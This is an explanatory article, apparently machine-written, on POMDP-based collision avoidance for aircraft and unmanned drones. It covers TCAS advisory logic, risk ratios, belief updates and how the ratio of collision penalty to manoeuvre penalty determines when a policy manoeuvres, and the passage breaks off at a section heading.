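# POMDP-based collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft and air traffic control, and the effect of the collision penalty

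## Collision avoidance as a decision under uncertainty

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and, when a collision looks likely within the next minute or so, issues an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Large passenger aircraft today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Since the 2000s researchers have developed another method, in which they model the traffic, the sensors and the penalty for each possible outcome, and a computer finds the behaviour with the lowest expected penalty. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which represents a series of decisions made when the true situation is hidden and the system must infer it from imperfect measurements. ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, grew out of this method, as did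 much research on unmanned aircraft and automated traffic control. In every case the designer must set a penalty for a collision and a penalty for a manoeuvre, and the ratio between them governs how readily the aircraft leaves its path.

By convention the aircraft that the system controls or advises is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder.

### Three layers of separation

Most flights never need a collision avoidance system, because two other layers of protection act first. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) begins with strategic separation, which is the design of the airspace and the planning of flights. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second layer is tactical separation, in which air traffic controllers follow the traffic on radar and give pilots headings and altitudes.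 Controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007). In less structured airspace, pilots keep their own separation by looking out of the window, which is called "see and avoid". A collision avoidance system acts when both layers have failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, and works independently of the controllers.

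For airliners the combination works very well. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. General aviation in the United States has about one in 4 million. It relies much more on the pilot's eyes, flies in dense traffic near airports, and mostly lacks collision avoidance equipment.

An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft. A pilot on the ground can react to sensor data, but the radio link adds delay and can drop out. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, with a remote pilot responding to its advice. Kuchar and Drumm report that risk rose sharply once the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude, and that with long enough delays TCAS could make a collision more likely than having no system.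 This is a reason to make the last layer of collision avoidance automatic.

TCAS detects only aircraft with a working transponder, a radio that answers interrogations, and some gliders, balloons and ultralights carry none. A drone with TCAS may therefore need radar or a camera as well, and the choice differs from one drone to the next. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues pointed out in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* (2010) that the airframes range from under a pound to many tons and that each sensor has its own weakness. Their model of the TCAS sensor has typical errors of 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and at five nautical miles that bearing error amounts to nearly a mile sideways. Their camera model is accurate to half a degree, but it gives no range and covers only part of the sky. It would be very hard to write and certify separate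 rules for every pairing of airframe and sensor, so they proposed generating the rules from models of the airframe and sensor.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders up to once a second and estimates each intruder's range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends both flight paths as straight lines. The central quantity is tau, the time to closest approach, which equals the range divided by the closing speed. An intruder four nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots has a tau of 24 seconds.

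Tau is misleading when two aircraft approach each other slowly. At a range of half a nautical mile and a closing speed of 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, although a small turn could bring the aircraft together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, which is always shorter and falls to zero once the intruder enters a protective sphere around the ownship. TCAS treats an intruder as a threat only if it passes both this range test and a corresponding altitude test (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*). Pilots first hear "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision. If the situation worsens, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to make a specific avoidance manoeuvre, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. Both times depend on altitude.

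TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent. In each projection, the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 ft/min, while the intruder continues straight. TCAS generally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. However, if the ownship can get enough separation without crossing the intruder's altitude, TCAS chooses the non-crossing direction even when crossing would give more.

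TCAS then selects the weakest advisory that provides the required separation. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an ownship descending at 1,000 ft/min needs 400 ft of separation from an intruder below. TCAS tests five vertical rates and selects the smallest change that achieves 400 ft, which is to slow the descent to 500 ft/min. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, the advisory would be "climb". If both aircraft carry TCAS, they coordinate over a data link so that one goes up and the other down. As the encounter develops, TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory.

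### Measuring the risk

Collisions are too rare, even in simulation, to give reliable statistics, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time. This definition lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point, and the larger number of events gives more reliable estimates, as *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains. The dimensions suit aircraft carrying people, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. A model that applies its collision penalty to every NMAC is therefore mostly penalizing events in which the aircraft do not collide.

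The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same set of encounters. A ratio of 1 means the system provides no benefit, and a ratio above 1 means it makes an NMAC more likely.

The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. Lincoln Laboratory built one for the United States from nine months of radar data, covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 observed encounters. These models usually combine a probability distribution over starting situations with another over how the motion changes from one time step to the next. Software can then sample from these distributions to generate as many artificial encounters as an analyst wants.

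Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from that model, with and without TCAS. Without it, about 3 encounters in 1,000 led to an NMAC, after weighting to correct for deliberate oversampling of dangerous cases. TCAS version 7.0 cut the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carried it and both pilots followed its advisories. Version 7.1 did very slightly better. The table gives the version 7.0 risk ratios beside earlier results from a European encounter model.

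| Equipment and pilot response | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS, the other only a transponder | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| Both have TCAS, both pilots respond | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores the advisory | 9.9% | 23.1% |

The same software has a much higher risk ratio in the European model when only one aircraft cooperates. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to vertical movement: 60 to 75% of aircraft in the US encounters fly level, against 35 to 55% in the European ones, and TCAS predicts altitude less accurately when an aircraft is climbing or descending. A risk ratio therefore depends on the encounter model as well as the system. It also doesn't measure absolute danger, which depends on how often encounters occur, and they were about seven times as frequent per flight hour in the US data as in the European data.

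Some of the remaining risk comes from TCAS itself. When both pilots responded, unresolved NMACs, which happened with or without the system, accounted for 1.30 of the 1.61 percentage points. The other 0.31 points came from induced NMACs, which happened only with the system. When one pilot ignored the advisory, the contribution from induced NMACs rose to 4.49 points.

The factor of 62 also assumes that pilots react after five seconds and reach the advised rate, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. Kuchar and Drumm found that only 13% of responses to climb advisories recorded around Boston in 2005 and early 2006 met that standard. In 24% of cases the pilot moved the opposite way, sometimes probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft.

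A collision avoidance system should also limit nuisance alerts, which are alerts in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. Two aircraft approaching parallel runways in clear weather may be close together with each crew watching the other aircraft, but TCAS has no input for visual contact and may issue an advisory during a demanding part of the flight. The Boston monitoring recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours, typically about ten times the rate in European airspace around airports. Repeated nuisance alerts disrupt traffic and may lead pilots to distrust the system.

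### Why the rules are hard to change

Even small changes to the TCAS logic, such as lowering a few thresholds so that it alerts later and gives fewer nuisance alerts, need extensive analysis before approval because their effects on collision risk and the alert rate are hard to predict. The logic accumulated over several decades, and Kochenderfer and colleagues describe parameters that engineers had tuned to varying extents and rules that nobody could still justify. A correction to the part that estimates when horizontal separation might be lost had unexpected effects on other parts.

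The straight-line projections are another weakness. They assume that the intruder follows a single path and that the pilot responds promptly, and they start from the trackers' single best estimate of the present situation, with no measure of its uncertainty. Engineers added many special rules to compensate, but these can still fail when behaviour departs from the assumptions, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested moving the engineering effort from the rules to the models. This would mean measuring how sensors, pilots and aircraft behave, agreeing on the penalties, and having a computer derive the logic again whenever the airspace changes.

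### A head-on encounter as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the simpler form of such a model, used when the system knows the true situation at every step. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a worked problem that accompanies the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, gives a small example in which two aircraft approach head-on at a constant closing speed and the ownship can change only its altitude.

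A *state* contains everything that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the ownship's vertical rate, its altitude relative to the intruder, the previous advisory and the number of seconds until the aircraft meet. Each second the system picks one of three *actions*: no advisory, climb at 5 m/s, or descend at 5 m/s.

The *transition probabilities*, written T(s, a, s′), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this problem, an advisory accelerates the ownship towards the advised rate by at most 1 m/s², and a random disturbance adds −2, 0 or +2 m/s² with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory will therefore have a vertical rate of −1, 1 or 3 m/s one second later, with a 25% chance that it is descending.

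*Rewards*, written R(s, a), represent the designer's priorities, and costs are negative rewards. In this problem, a collision penalty of 1 applies if the aircraft are within 50 m vertically when they meet. A manoeuvre cost of 0.01 applies each time the advisory changes, not for every second it stays in force. The penalty ratio, which is the collision penalty divided by the manoeuvre cost, is therefore 100.

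"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include the previous advisory, because otherwise there would be no way to tell whether an action changes it. Kochenderfer and colleagues use a somewhat fuller version with five variables, which gives each aircraft its own vertical rate and tracks the pilot's five-second delay. It still represents only a head-on encounter in a vertical plane. In three dimensions, two aircraft can be well apart sideways at their closest approach. An adequate model of the real problem may need as many as 10 million states, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012).

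A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected discounted return,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and E denotes the average over all the ways in which chance could make the encounter unfold. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives later rewards less weight and keeps an endless sum finite. An encounter that ends after a fixed number of seconds can do without discounting, which amounts to setting γ to 1. Where a designer does discount, the choice alters the balance of costs. With γ = 0.95 and one-second steps, a collision 20 seconds ahead counts for only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of its stated penalty, while an advisory issued now costs its full price.

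### Hidden states and the belief update

An MDP already covers what Katz and colleagues call outcome uncertainty, the doubt about what the aircraft will do next. State uncertainty, the doubt about where they are now, calls for a POMDP. It adds a set of possible *observations*, such as altitude reports, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. Since the system cannot look up the state, the policy has to work from a *belief* b, a probability distribution over the states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, in the form that Temizer and colleagues use:

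b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the transition probabilities to advance the old belief by one step. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that only two states matter, the intruder being above or below the ownship, and that the belief starts at 0.6 for above and 0.4 for below. The aircraft have a 0.1 chance of swapping vertical positions in the next second. After that second, the probability of "above" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for "below". A noisy altitude report, of a kind that is right 80% of the time, then indicates that the intruder is above. Multiplying each probability by the likelihood of that report gives 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 for above and 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084 for below.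 Dividing each product by their sum, 0.548, gives a new belief of 0.85 for above and 0.15 for below.

If the next report places the intruder below, the same calculation lowers the probability of "above" to 0.47. A tracker that passed on only the more likely state would have output "above" and then "below", without indicating that the probability of "below" was only 0.53.

An error rate of one in five is plausible for aircraft at nearly the same height. Temizer and colleagues model the altimetry error with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, at a scale of 40 ft. Ignoring the rounding of reports to 25 ft steps, an intruder 37 ft above the ownship would appear to be below it about 20% of the time. They also assume that the error stays constant throughout an encounter, so successive reports share the same error. An update that treats these reports as independent evidence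 becomes overconfident unless the model includes the error as part of the hidden state.

The belief then determines the action. An optimal policy for a finite encounter can be written as a list of vectors, each paired with an action and containing the expected return for each state. The system averages each vector's numbers, using the belief as weights, and takes the action whose vector has the highest average. For example, descending might be worth −0.02 if the intruder is above and −0.50 if it is below, climbing the reverse, and waiting one more second −0.10 either way. At a belief of 0.85 that the intruder is above, descending averages about −0.09, slightly better than waiting. After the contradictory report, descending averages −0.28 and climbing −0.24, so the best action is to wait for another measurement.

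## How the size of the collision penalty decides when an aircraft manoeuvres

The returns used to choose between actions depend on the penalties the designer sets. For a single decision, a short formula gives the point at which a manoeuvre becomes worthwhile.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the ownship has one chance to manoeuvre. A collision costs C, and the manoeuvre costs m, charged once. The collision probability is p₀ if the ownship keeps its path and p₁ if it manoeuvres. The expected costs are:

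- keeping the path: p₀C
- manoeuvring: m + p₁C

Manoeuvring is cheaper when m + p₁C is less than p₀C, which rearranges to

p₀ − p₁ > m/C.

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the penalty ratio. At a ratio of 100, a manoeuvre is worthwhile if it lowers the collision probability by more than 1 percentage point. At a ratio of 10,000, the threshold is 0.01 percentage points. The ratio is therefore the largest number of manoeuvres the designer will accept to prevent one collision.

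The rule depends on how much the manoeuvre reduces the risk, so a high risk alone does not justify one. In a policy that Kochenderfer and colleagues computed at a ratio of 10, the system gave no advisory when the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude with only a few seconds left, even though the risk was high. Their model pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory given with less time left cannot change the outcome. In that case p₀ equals p₁, and an advisory would only add its own penalty. With a faster pilot, the region without advisories shrinks.

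When the state is hidden, p₀ and p₁ are averages over the belief. Suppose that level flight carries a 10% collision risk, and that descending carries a 1% risk if the intruder is above and a 40% risk if it is below. If the belief gives an 85% chance that the intruder is above, descending has an average risk of about 6.9%. This is 3.1 percentage points lower than in level flight, so descending is worthwhile at any ratio above about 32. If the chances are instead 47% above and 53% below, descending has a risk of about 22%, and climbing, with the mirror-image risks, has a risk of about 19%. Both are riskier than staying level, so no collision penalty, however large, makes either worthwhile.

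### Why only the ratio matters

Multiplying every reward in a model by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. Temizer and colleagues point this out about their own reward settings. A collision penalty of 1 with a manoeuvre cost of 0.01 gives the same behaviour as a penalty of 1,000 with a cost of 10, so the manoeuvre cost must be known to judge how cautious a collision penalty of 10,000 makes the aircraft.

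The same reasoning extends from one decision to a whole policy. If the model charges each cost at most once and does not discount, the expected cost of a policy is

C × (probability of a collision) + m × (probability of a manoeuvre).

Kochenderfer and colleagues use this form, with a collision cost of 1 and an alert cost λ, so their penalty ratio is 1/λ. They prove that no policy with the same alert rate as the optimal policy has a lower collision rate, because its weighted sum would then be smaller than the optimal policy's. By the same argument, no policy with the same collision rate has fewer alerts. Once a policy is optimal for its model, changing the ratio can lower one rate only by raising the other. Reducing both requires a change such as a better sensor or a more agile aircraft.

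### When the aircraft can wait

Real encounters last many seconds, and the ownship can often wait for another measurement. Consider an intruder that has a 2% chance of being on a collision course. A manoeuvre now always works. Waiting reveals whether the intruder is on a collision course, but a late escape then fails 10% of the time. The ownship has three sensible policies:

- *Act at once.* The cost is m, and there is no collision risk.
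- *Wait, and manoeuvre only if the threat is real.* The ownship manoeuvres in 2% of encounters and collides in 10% of those, so the expected cost is 0.02m + 0.002C.
- *Never act.* The expected cost is 0.02C.

Waiting is better than never acting when 0.018C is greater than 0.02m, so the collision penalty C must be more than about 1.1 times the manoeuvre penalty m. Acting at once is better than waiting when 0.002C is greater than 0.98m, so C must be more than 490 times m. The table gives the results for 10,000 such encounters.

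| Penalty ratio | Best policy | Collisions | Manoeuvres | Unnecessary manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | Never act | 200 (2%) | 0 | None |
| 1.1 to 490 | Wait, then act if the threat is real | 20 (0.2%) | 200 | None |
| Above 490 | Act at once | 0 | 10,000 | 9,800 (98%) |

The value of 490 can also be calculated by comparing acting at once with waiting. Acting at once adds 9,800 manoeuvres and prevents 20 collisions, or 490 extra manoeuvres for each collision prevented.

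Raising the ratio from 10 to 480 has no effect on the number of manoeuvres, but raising it from 480 to 500, across the boundary, increases the number fiftyfold. In real traffic the change is more gradual because the probability of a collision course varies between encounters. If that probability is q and the rest of the example stays the same, acting at once is best when q exceeds 10/(ratio + 10). This threshold is about 9% at a ratio of 100, 1% at a ratio of 1,000 and 0.1% at a ratio of 10,000.

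To apply the break-even rule to a longer encounter, p₀ has to be the collision probability when the ownship keeps its path for now and makes the best choice later. The manoeuvre cost has to be the extra cost of acting now, which here is 0.98m. Comparing only "act now" with "never act" gives a break-even ratio of 50, so the ownship would manoeuvre immediately at ratios from 50 to 490, where waiting has a lower expected cost.

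Kochenderfer and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a collision is certain without an alert. Alerting now leaves some chance of a collision, but alerting one step later always prevents it. A system that alerts whenever the collision probability without an alert passes a threshold will alert immediately, and the aircraft will sometimes collide. The optimal policy instead waits one step before alerting.

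Alerting early can work better than waiting, though. The same researchers simulated three rules based on probability thresholds in a simplified head-on encounter. The first alerted as soon as the collision probability without an alert passed the threshold. The second waited until only one alert would still keep the risk below the threshold, and the third waited as long as possible. All three performed similarly, but the earliest rule had the lowest collision rate for almost any given alert rate.

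The value of waiting also depends on the sensor. If the second measurement in the two-stage example is right only 90% of the time, an ownship that waits and follows it manoeuvres in 11.6% of encounters, and about 84% of those manoeuvres are unnecessary. It collides in 0.38% of encounters, because it misses some threats and escapes too late from others. The range of ratios in which waiting is best narrows from 1.1–490 to about 7.2–233. With a noisier sensor, it is therefore best to ignore the traffic at more of the low ratios and to manoeuvre before the second measurement at more of the high ones.

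A common approximation called QMDP, which Kochenderfer and colleagues recommend for this kind of problem, assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear at the next step. In this example, it would calculate the value of waiting as if the second measurement were perfect, so the ownship would still wait at ratios between 233 and 490, where acting at once is better.

### Very small, very large and infinite penalties

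A manoeuvre can reduce the probability of a collision by at most 100 percentage points, so if the collision penalty is no larger than the penalty for manoeuvring, manoeuvring is never worthwhile and the aircraft never manoeuvres to avoid traffic. When Kochenderfer and colleagues raised the penalty for alerting towards the collision penalty, their system almost stopped alerting. About 80% of the test encounters still ended safely, the same share as with no system, because most of them were never on course for a collision.

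At the other extreme, a large enough finite penalty makes the aircraft minimise its collision probability first. The manoeuvre cost then only decides between policies with the same collision probability. In the two-stage example this happens at any ratio above 490, so a ratio of a billion gives the same behaviour as a ratio of 500.

In a realistic model this limit can be very high, because some manoeuvres reduce the risk only slightly. If a turn lowers the collision probability from two in a million to one in a million, it is worthwhile only above a ratio of one million. As the ratio rises towards the limit, the aircraft adds manoeuvres against less and less likely threats, and each added manoeuvre prevents fewer collisions than the one before.

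An infinite collision penalty doesn't help to choose between policies when every policy carries some risk of collision, even for a designer who believes that no number of avoided manoeuvres is worth a life. Every policy then has the same infinite expected cost, as Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. They study problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal but may enter a "dead end", a state from which it cannot reach the goal. One of their examples is an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm.

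The two-stage example avoids this problem only because acting at once carries no risk. If acting at once left a collision probability of 0.01%, the three policies would have collision probabilities of 0.01%, 0.2% and 2%. With an infinite collision penalty, all three would have the same infinite expected penalty, although the third is 200 times as dangerous as the first.

For problems of this kind, Kolobov and colleagues propose minimising the probability of failure first, then choosing the policy with the lowest cost among those that achieve the minimum. They show that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same policy, so an infinite penalty has no advantage over a large finite one. Both have the same drawback for aviation, because any reduction in collision risk, however small, would justify any number of manoeuvres.

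### Why the stated ratio can mislead

Dividing the collision penalty by the manoeuvre penalty gives the number of manoeuvres that count as much as one collision only if the model applies each penalty once, does not discount future penalties, and applies the collision penalty only to actual collisions. Most models do not meet at least one of these conditions.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and manoeuvring carries a penalty of 1 for every one-second step. The collision penalty is 100 times the penalty for one step, but only 5 times the total penalty for a 20-second manoeuvre. That manoeuvre is worthwhile only if it reduces the collision probability by at least 20 percentage points. If the designer changes to half-second steps and keeps the same penalty per step, the required reduction doubles to 40 points.

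Penalising each step of a manoeuvre also gives the ownship a reason to delay. If the manoeuvre will last until the aircraft pass each other, each step of waiting avoids one penalty, even if the ownship learns nothing in the meantime. With a one-off manoeuvre penalty, waiting reduces the expected penalty only if the manoeuvre may turn out to be unnecessary.

The collision penalty can also accumulate. Temizer and colleagues apply a penalty of 1,000 for every step the intruder spends inside a protected zone that extends 500 ft horizontally from the aircraft. An intruder that passes straight through the middle of this zone spends about 2 seconds inside at a relative speed of 500 ft/s, and about 20 seconds at 50 ft/s. With one-second steps, the slow encounter incurs ten times the penalty of the fast one, although either could end in a collision.

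Discounting reduces the penalty for a future collision but not for a manoeuvre made now, so it lowers the effective ratio between the two. At γ = 0.95 per second, a stated ratio of 100 becomes about 60 for a collision 10 seconds away and 13 for one 40 seconds away. A distant threat must therefore pose a higher collision risk to trigger a manoeuvre than the stated ratio suggests, and the aircraft manoeuvres later.

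Suppose the ownship in the two-stage example can act either 20 or 10 seconds before the possible collision. Discounting at 0.95 per second then raises the boundary between waiting and acting at once from 490 to about 1,380, and the boundary below which the ownship never acts from 1.1 to about 1.9.

The effect of discounting depends on step length as well as on γ. A factor of 0.95 reduces a penalty 48 seconds ahead to about 9% of its value with one-second steps, but only to about 66% with six-second steps. The model with six-second steps would need a factor of about 0.74 to match the faster decline.

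Many models apply the collision penalty to every near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which one aircraft enters the protected zone around another. Since at most about one NMAC in ten is an actual collision, a penalty ratio of 100 for an NMAC is equivalent to a ratio of at least 1,000 for a collision.

The gap between an NMAC and a collision is wider for small drones. Many have wingspans of 15 ft or less, according to *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems*. Two such drones flying side by side can touch only if their centres are within about 15 ft of each other, 3% of the 500 ft in the NMAC definition. If passing distances are spread evenly, fewer than 3% of their NMACs would be collisions, so a ratio of 100 for an NMAC would be equivalent to one of more than 3,000 for a collision.

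Enlarging the penalised zone can outweigh a cut in the penalty. For their partially observable model, Temizer and colleagues doubled the zone's dimensions to 1,000 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically and halved the penalty to 500 for each time step an intruder is inside. If intruders pass at evenly spread distances, about four times as many enter the larger zone, and each stays about twice as long. The average total penalty from passing traffic is therefore about four times what it was, even with the penalty per step halved.

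A penalty on a zone also stops abruptly at the zone's boundary. Under the NMAC definition, a pass with 99 ft of vertical separation incurs the same penalty as a direct hit, while one with 101 ft incurs none.

The stated ratio describes a policy's behaviour only in the model used to compute that policy. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed their policy for head-on encounters at a ratio of 10, then tested it in realistic three-dimensional encounters. Without a collision avoidance system, 3.11 encounters per 1,000 led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The policy reduced this to 0.42 and gave advisories in 131 encounters per 1,000, or about 49 such encounters for each NMAC prevented.

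At the stated ratio of 10, having no system would have incurred a smaller total penalty than using the policy. The policy alerted too often because its model assumed that the aircraft would lose all horizontal separation, which is rare in realistic encounters. TCAS gave 380 more advisories per 1,000 encounters than the computed policy and prevented 0.25 more NMACs. That is about 1,500 extra advisories for each additional NMAC prevented, a much higher rate than the policy's.

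### Comparing published settings

The 2011 drone model that Bai, Hsu and colleagues describe in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs* has a penalty of 10,000 for an NMAC and 0.1 for each step in which the ownship climbs, descends or turns. The system issues a command every six seconds, so it can incur the manoeuvre penalty about eight times in an encounter of about 50 seconds. The table compares this model with three others, before discounting.

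| Model | Collision penalty | Manoeuvre cost | Stated ratio | Ratio for a whole manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* | 1, once | 0.01 per change of advisory | 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 1, once | 0.1, once | 10 | 10 |
| Temizer and colleagues, perfect sensor | 1,000 per step in the zone | 0.1 to 30 per step at full vertical speed | 33 to 10,000 | 1.7 to 500, for 20 seconds at full vertical speed and one step in the zone |
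| Bai and colleagues | 10,000 for an NMAC | 0.1 per step | 100,000 | 12,500, for eight steps |

In the textbook problem *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, cancelling an advisory carries the same penalty as starting one. The ratio of the collision penalty to the total advisory penalty is therefore 100 if the advisory stays in force until the aircraft meet, and 50 if the system cancels it earlier. Keeping an advisory in force carries no penalty, so cancelling it early does not reduce the advisory penalty.

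The stated ratios suggest that the drone model is 1,000 times as cautious as the textbook problem, but for a whole manoeuvre the difference is 125 to 250 times. A manoeuvre that lasts the whole encounter is worthwhile in the drone model if it reduces the NMAC probability by more than 0.008 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points in the textbook problem. These figures are approximate because Bai and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor they do not report. The protected zones also differ, since the textbook penalty applies within 50 m (about 164 ft) vertically, while the NMAC limit is 100 ft.

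The models also differ in what their manoeuvre penalties measure. The drone model and the model by Temizer and colleagues penalise any climb or descent, including one that was part of the flight plan. An aircraft already climbing when the encounter begins can therefore reduce its penalty by levelling off, even if this takes it off its planned path.

### Accepting risk and manoeuvring hard

The penalty ratio determines how much risk the aircraft accepts before it manoeuvres. It does not directly set how hard the aircraft manoeuvres, but waiting often makes a hard manoeuvre necessary, so an aircraft following a risk-tolerant policy may manoeuvre rarely but sharply. For example, to move 100 ft vertically from level flight in 20 seconds, an aircraft needs a steady acceleration of 0.5 ft/s². If it waits until 5 seconds remain, it needs 8 ft/s², or about 0.25 g, and reaches a vertical speed of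 2,400 ft/min.

The form of the manoeuvre cost also matters. Temizer and colleagues made it proportional to vertical speed, and their policy mostly chose full acceleration up, full acceleration down or none, although 17 accelerations were available. A likely reason is that vertical speed added up over time equals the height gained or lost, so moving 100 ft has about the same total cost whether it takes 5 seconds or 20. Manoeuvring gently therefore doesn't reduce the cost, while waiting may show that no manoeuvre is needed.

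The fixed penalty per step in the drone model favours hard manoeuvres more strongly. A gentle climb lasting 18 seconds incurs three penalties, while a sharp one completed within 6 seconds incurs one. A policy from such a model can be cautious enough to respond to a very small collision risk and still manoeuvre hard.

A designer who wants gentle manoeuvres has to penalise acceleration itself. If the penalty is the square of the acceleration summed over time, it is 5 units for the 20-second manoeuvre and 320 for the 5-second one. This acceleration penalty favours starting early, and that effect does not depend on the collision penalty.

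## Early unmanned-aircraft models and the measured trade between risk and manoeuvring

A designer can work out the effect of the penalty ratio by hand when there are only two or three policies to compare. A realistic encounter allows far too many policies for this, so the designer has to compute a policy at each ratio and test it in simulation. A group from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory did this for an unmanned aircraft in three connected works. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) tested POMDP policies for several sensors at a single setting of the costs. They wrote that they had chosen the relative cost of manoeuvring and colliding arbitrarily and would vary it next. Temizer and colleagues published that experiment in 2010. Temizer's doctoral thesis, *Planning under Uncertainty for Dynamic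 Collision Avoidance* (2011), explained the results more fully and added a second planner with a different cost.

### Five variables and seventeen accelerations

The simulator describes each aircraft with 13 numbers, including its position, orientation, speed and rates of turn, so an encounter between two aircraft needs 26. Even with only two possible values for each number, a model would have 2²⁶ states, or about 67 million. Temizer and colleagues reduced the encounter to five variables:

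- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the vertical distance between them
- the rate at which the horizontal distance is changing
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the ownship's vertical speed

These variables describe motion in the vertical plane that contains both aircraft and rotates to follow the intruder. They omit the intruder's bearing, which is its direction ahead or to one side, so the model cannot distinguish an intruder that will pass half a mile to the left from one approaching head-on. The advantage is that the model does not depend on bearing, the least accurate measurement that TCAS makes.

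The solver needed a finite list of states, so the researchers divided each variable into a few ranges, from three for the closing speed to ten for the vertical distance. With a few extra states for flight before and after the encounter, the model had 6,768 states. They didn't use finer ranges because the model then took too long to solve.

Every second, the system chooses one of 17 vertical accelerations, from 8 ft/s² (about 0.25 g) downwards to 8 ft/s² upwards. It cannot turn the aircraft or change its airspeed. The performance limits are those of Global Hawk, which flies at 100 to 180 knots, climbs at up to 3,500 ft/min and descends at up to 4,000 ft/min.

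The model's intruder does not react to the ownship and changes speed at random. Its vertical acceleration in any second is zero with probability 0.4, and otherwise 5 or 10 ft/s² up or down. Its horizontal acceleration can reach 300 ft/s², or more than 9 g, which no airliner or light aircraft could manage. The policies are therefore optimal against an intruder much more erratic than real traffic. Temizer and colleagues had not fitted these numbers to the radar data, and they expected a better match to improve performance significantly.

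The model applies a collision penalty of 1,000 for each step the intruder is in the protected zone, and a manoeuvre penalty at each step proportional to the ownship's vertical speed. Temizer's thesis gives the collision penalty as 500 but reports identical results, so one of the two figures is probably an error. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a collision 20 seconds ahead keeps 82% of its penalty and the system gains little by postponing it.

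With a perfect sensor, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The researchers solved it by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values converge. This was fast enough to compute a separate policy for each of 11 manoeuvre costs.

### Testing in 15,000 encounters

The researchers drew 15,000 encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, each with scripted manoeuvres for both aircraft. The intruder always followed its script, but the collision avoidance system could override the ownship's. As in the TCAS safety studies, they oversampled close passes and weighted the results to compensate. They used the ownship's average vertical speed, up or down, as a measure of how much it manoeuvred.

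The 2009 report describes 15,000 encounters as roughly what a reasonable estimate of the NMAC probability requires, and expresses the hope of using hundreds of thousands in future. Sample size matters most for the safest policies. With about 3 NMACs per 1,000 encounters when there is no system, a risk ratio of 0.0007 corresponds to about 2 NMACs in a million encounters. Estimating so small a rate from 15,000 encounters depends on a few close passes and their weights. The published tables give no margins of error, so small differences between the lowest risk ratios mean little.

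### Raising the manoeuvre cost

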